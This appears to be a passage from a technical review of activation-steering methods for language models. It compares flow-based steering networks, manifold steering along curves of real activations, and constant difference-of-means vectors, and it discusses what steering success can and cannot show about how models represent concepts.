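Jin and colleagues trained the network on text illustrating about 16,000 concepts and tested it on 100 new ones, using a score from 0 to 2 that combines presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. On Gemma 2 2B, the network scored 1.015, compared with 0.762 for describing the concept in the prompt. On Gemma 2 9B, the network scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. Differences of means, each built for its own concept, scored 0.178 on the 2B model and 0.322 on the 9B model. The method makes few assumptions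 about geometry, but it needs 97.6 million parameters on the smaller model.

On the smaller model, a single move scored 0.837, which already beat prompting. Three moves raised the score to 1.015, and ten raised it to 1.020. The learned paths were curved. The early moves had cosine similarities below 0.25 with the later ones, which mostly pointed in similar directions. The researchers conclude that effective steering requires curved, multi-step interventions.

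That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The language model receives only the final state, so the bend in the path describes how the steering network arrives at its edit. Using more moves also runs the steering network more times, and the extra computation could account for the gain. The training objective also penalised different concepts for having similar velocities on the last move but not on earlier ones. This might encourage paths that begin together and then turn apart, which is the pattern the researchers found.

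### Moving along a curve of real activations

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) base their intervention on the geometry of the activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple arithmetic questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. At layer 28, they averaged the hidden states for all questions with the same answer, such as Wednesday, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. A curve or surface of this kind is called a manifold. Their intervention replaces the hidden state with a point on the curve and moves that point along the curve from one answer to another.

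The edit depends on the concept's starting value and its target. The method assumes that a researcher can list the concept's values and that the activations between them follow a smooth curve. The researchers compared this with moving along the straight line between the same two averages. Both paths end at the same hidden state, so the curve offers no advantage if the aim is just to change one answer into another.

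The two paths produce different outputs between their endpoints. On the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight line, probability can jump between days that aren't neighbours. To measure this difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the output probabilities the model produces without intervention. On average, outputs from the straight paths were 2.8 times as far from this curve as outputs from the curved paths.

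They also ran the test in reverse, starting with outputs along the natural curve and searching for hidden states that would produce them. The resulting paths scored between 0.47 and 0.78 on a measure of agreement with the activation curve, where 1 is perfect, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42.

This is better evidence about the model than a high steering score, because the researchers fitted the activation curve without using any steered outputs. But the reverse search covered only 32 dimensions, the ones along which ordinary activations vary most. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, where the hidden state probably reflects the answer the model is about to give. The questions have whole days as answers, so the researchers had to interpolate each curve between days. This matters especially for weekdays, which Gupta and colleagues found behave like separate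 states.

The same approach worked for positions on a grid that the model learned from its prompt, and moving along one axis left the position on the other nearly unchanged. Applying it to refusal or harmfulness would be harder, because neither has an obvious list of ordered values.

### Why a flexible method can win with a fixed concept direction

Suppose a concept has the same direction in every context, but later layers respond to it differently depending on the context. A small push of fixed length changes behaviour most when it is along the gradient g(h). A constant vector of the same length at an angle θ to the gradient has cos θ times that effect, or half of it at 60°. If the gradient's direction varies between inputs, a method that changes direction can therefore steer better than a constant vector, even though the concept's direction is fixed. Better steering is evidence that either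 the representation or its use depends on the input, but it doesn't show which.

The best layer for an intervention may also vary with the input. Gadgil and colleagues trained a predictor to choose a layer for each input, then added the constant vector for that layer. On Llama 2 7B, this raised the share of inputs for which the model's behavior shifted as intended from 75.4% to 84.6%. Some inputs that seem to need a different direction may just need the vector at a different layer.

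Flexible methods also have more parameters and settings to tune, which gives them more chances to succeed. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a two-layer network with 100 hidden units has about 820,000 parameters, 200 times as many as a constant vector. *IDEEA* tested 45 combinations of settings for each selection rule, and nine for a constant vector on the same kind of heads. The researchers used cross-validation, choosing the settings on four-fifths of the questions and scoring them on the rest. This prevents much of the bias from trying more settings, but it doesn't correct for a badly designed baseline.

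Directly comparing a flexible edit with a constant vector doesn't show whether a constant direction would be enough, either. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained small changes to a model's attention weights, so that the effect on the hidden state depends on the context. For 150 concepts, they compared the average shift in the hidden state with a difference-of-means vector. The two agreed more for broad changes, such as the output language or format, than for changes such as how to frame an argument. But averaging hides variation between inputs, and Jafari and colleagues point out that low agreement with one constant direction doesn't rule out that a different one would work.

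### What an expressive map can prove

A more general objection comes from research on causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher translates the network's hidden state into the algorithm's variables, changes one of them, translates the variables back into a hidden state and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Researchers usually restrict the translation to linear functions.

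Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any such restriction, and under reasonable assumptions, one can map any neural network to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different hidden state, the translation can identify the input, carry out the algorithm itself and select a hidden state that produces the required output. The test then succeeds even if the network never used the algorithm.

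A linear translation may miss real non-linear structure, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies once researchers allow non-linear translations.

A steering network can do something similar. If it computes the right answer from the hidden state and adds a vector that produces that answer, the steered model behaves well whether or not it represents the concept in the way the edits suggest. The theorem doesn't show that this happens in any particular method, since a network with 100 hidden units is heavily restricted. But it means that success with an expressive enough edit is no evidence about how the model represents the concept.

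*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and represents non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear representations. The weekday circles are not an exception, and the curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted may not be either, because each circle or curve lies within a linear subspace and each value on it could have its own direction.

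Supporters of flexible methods have three replies, which answer different parts of the objection:

- **Held-out inputs.** A method that works on new inputs hasn't just memorised its training examples. The flow-based method even worked on new concepts. But a network that has learned to answer the question will also do well on new inputs.
- **Matched budgets.** Comparing methods at the same loss in quality rules out the possibility that one simply pushes harder. It doesn't rule out extra computation by the steering network.
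- **Natural outputs.** If an edit produces the same patterns of output as the unsteered model, it is more likely to be using the model's own structure. This is the strongest reply when, as in manifold steering, the researchers didn't train the edit to produce those outputs.

A simpler experiment would separate the effect of context from the effect of using a more flexible method. A researcher could compute one constant vector in context A and another in context B, using equal numbers of examples, and test both vectors in both contexts at the same strength. If each vector worked best in its own context, neither extra parameters nor extra tuning could explain the difference.

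### How the best method depends on the amount of data

Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024), in *Steering Clear*, compared constant vectors with more expressive edits on a toy classification task. They made the task harder by packing more features into each dimension, steering more attributes at once, or giving the steered attribute more possible values. Constant vectors performed worse as the task got harder, while the expressive edits performed worse only when data were scarce. With few examples, constant vectors usually outperformed the expressive edits, regardless of the task's difficulty.

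This is the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error described earlier, and it makes either kind of win hard to interpret alone. A constant vector can outperform a better-suited edit because there are too few examples to fit that edit, so the vector's success doesn't show that the concept has one direction.

Results from language models fit this pattern. The flow-based method overtook prompting on new concepts only after training on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. *IDEEA* did worse with fewer restrictions. Its TruthfulQA score fell by an average of 0.033 when each input could combine any negative cluster with any positive one, compared with the nearest-cluster rule. Letting the data determine the number of clusters in each head lowered the score by another 0.041.

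The toy study didn't include language models, continuous features or features that share dimensions, so it doesn't show how many examples a real concept needs. It does suggest starting with a constant vector for a behaviour that is either present or absent, such as refusal, when there are a few hundred examples, and with a more flexible edit for a concept with many values and thousands of examples.
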